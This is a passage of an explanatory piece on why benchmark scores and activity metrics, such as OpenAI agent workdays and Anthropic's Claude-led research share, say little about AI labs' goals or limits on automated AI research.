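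Scores can also mislead people about an organization's goals. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than others. A company's published gains will therefore tend to be in mathematics and programming, whatever its priorities. He says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but has not made this a priority, because it considers automated AI research and alignment more urgent. Someone who judged the company's aims from its hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026 might well have concluded that mathematical research was a priority.

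Measures of activity have similar limits. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but The Rundown AI notes that this figure doesn't measure the quality of the work. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, but the index behind this estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Neither number shows whether either company would consider some amount of automation sufficient.

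To judge whether the programme is open-ended, an auditor has to look at what the organization commits itself to and what it gives up. OpenAI gave up two weeks of training on its most advanced models in July, which is better evidence that it accepts limits than a statement would be. Its written conditions for going further concern safety, human control and democratic choice, and it says that its reasons for building automated research don't make rapid self-improvement "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Neither of its two *Research acceleration* reports names a level of research ability that the company would consider enough.
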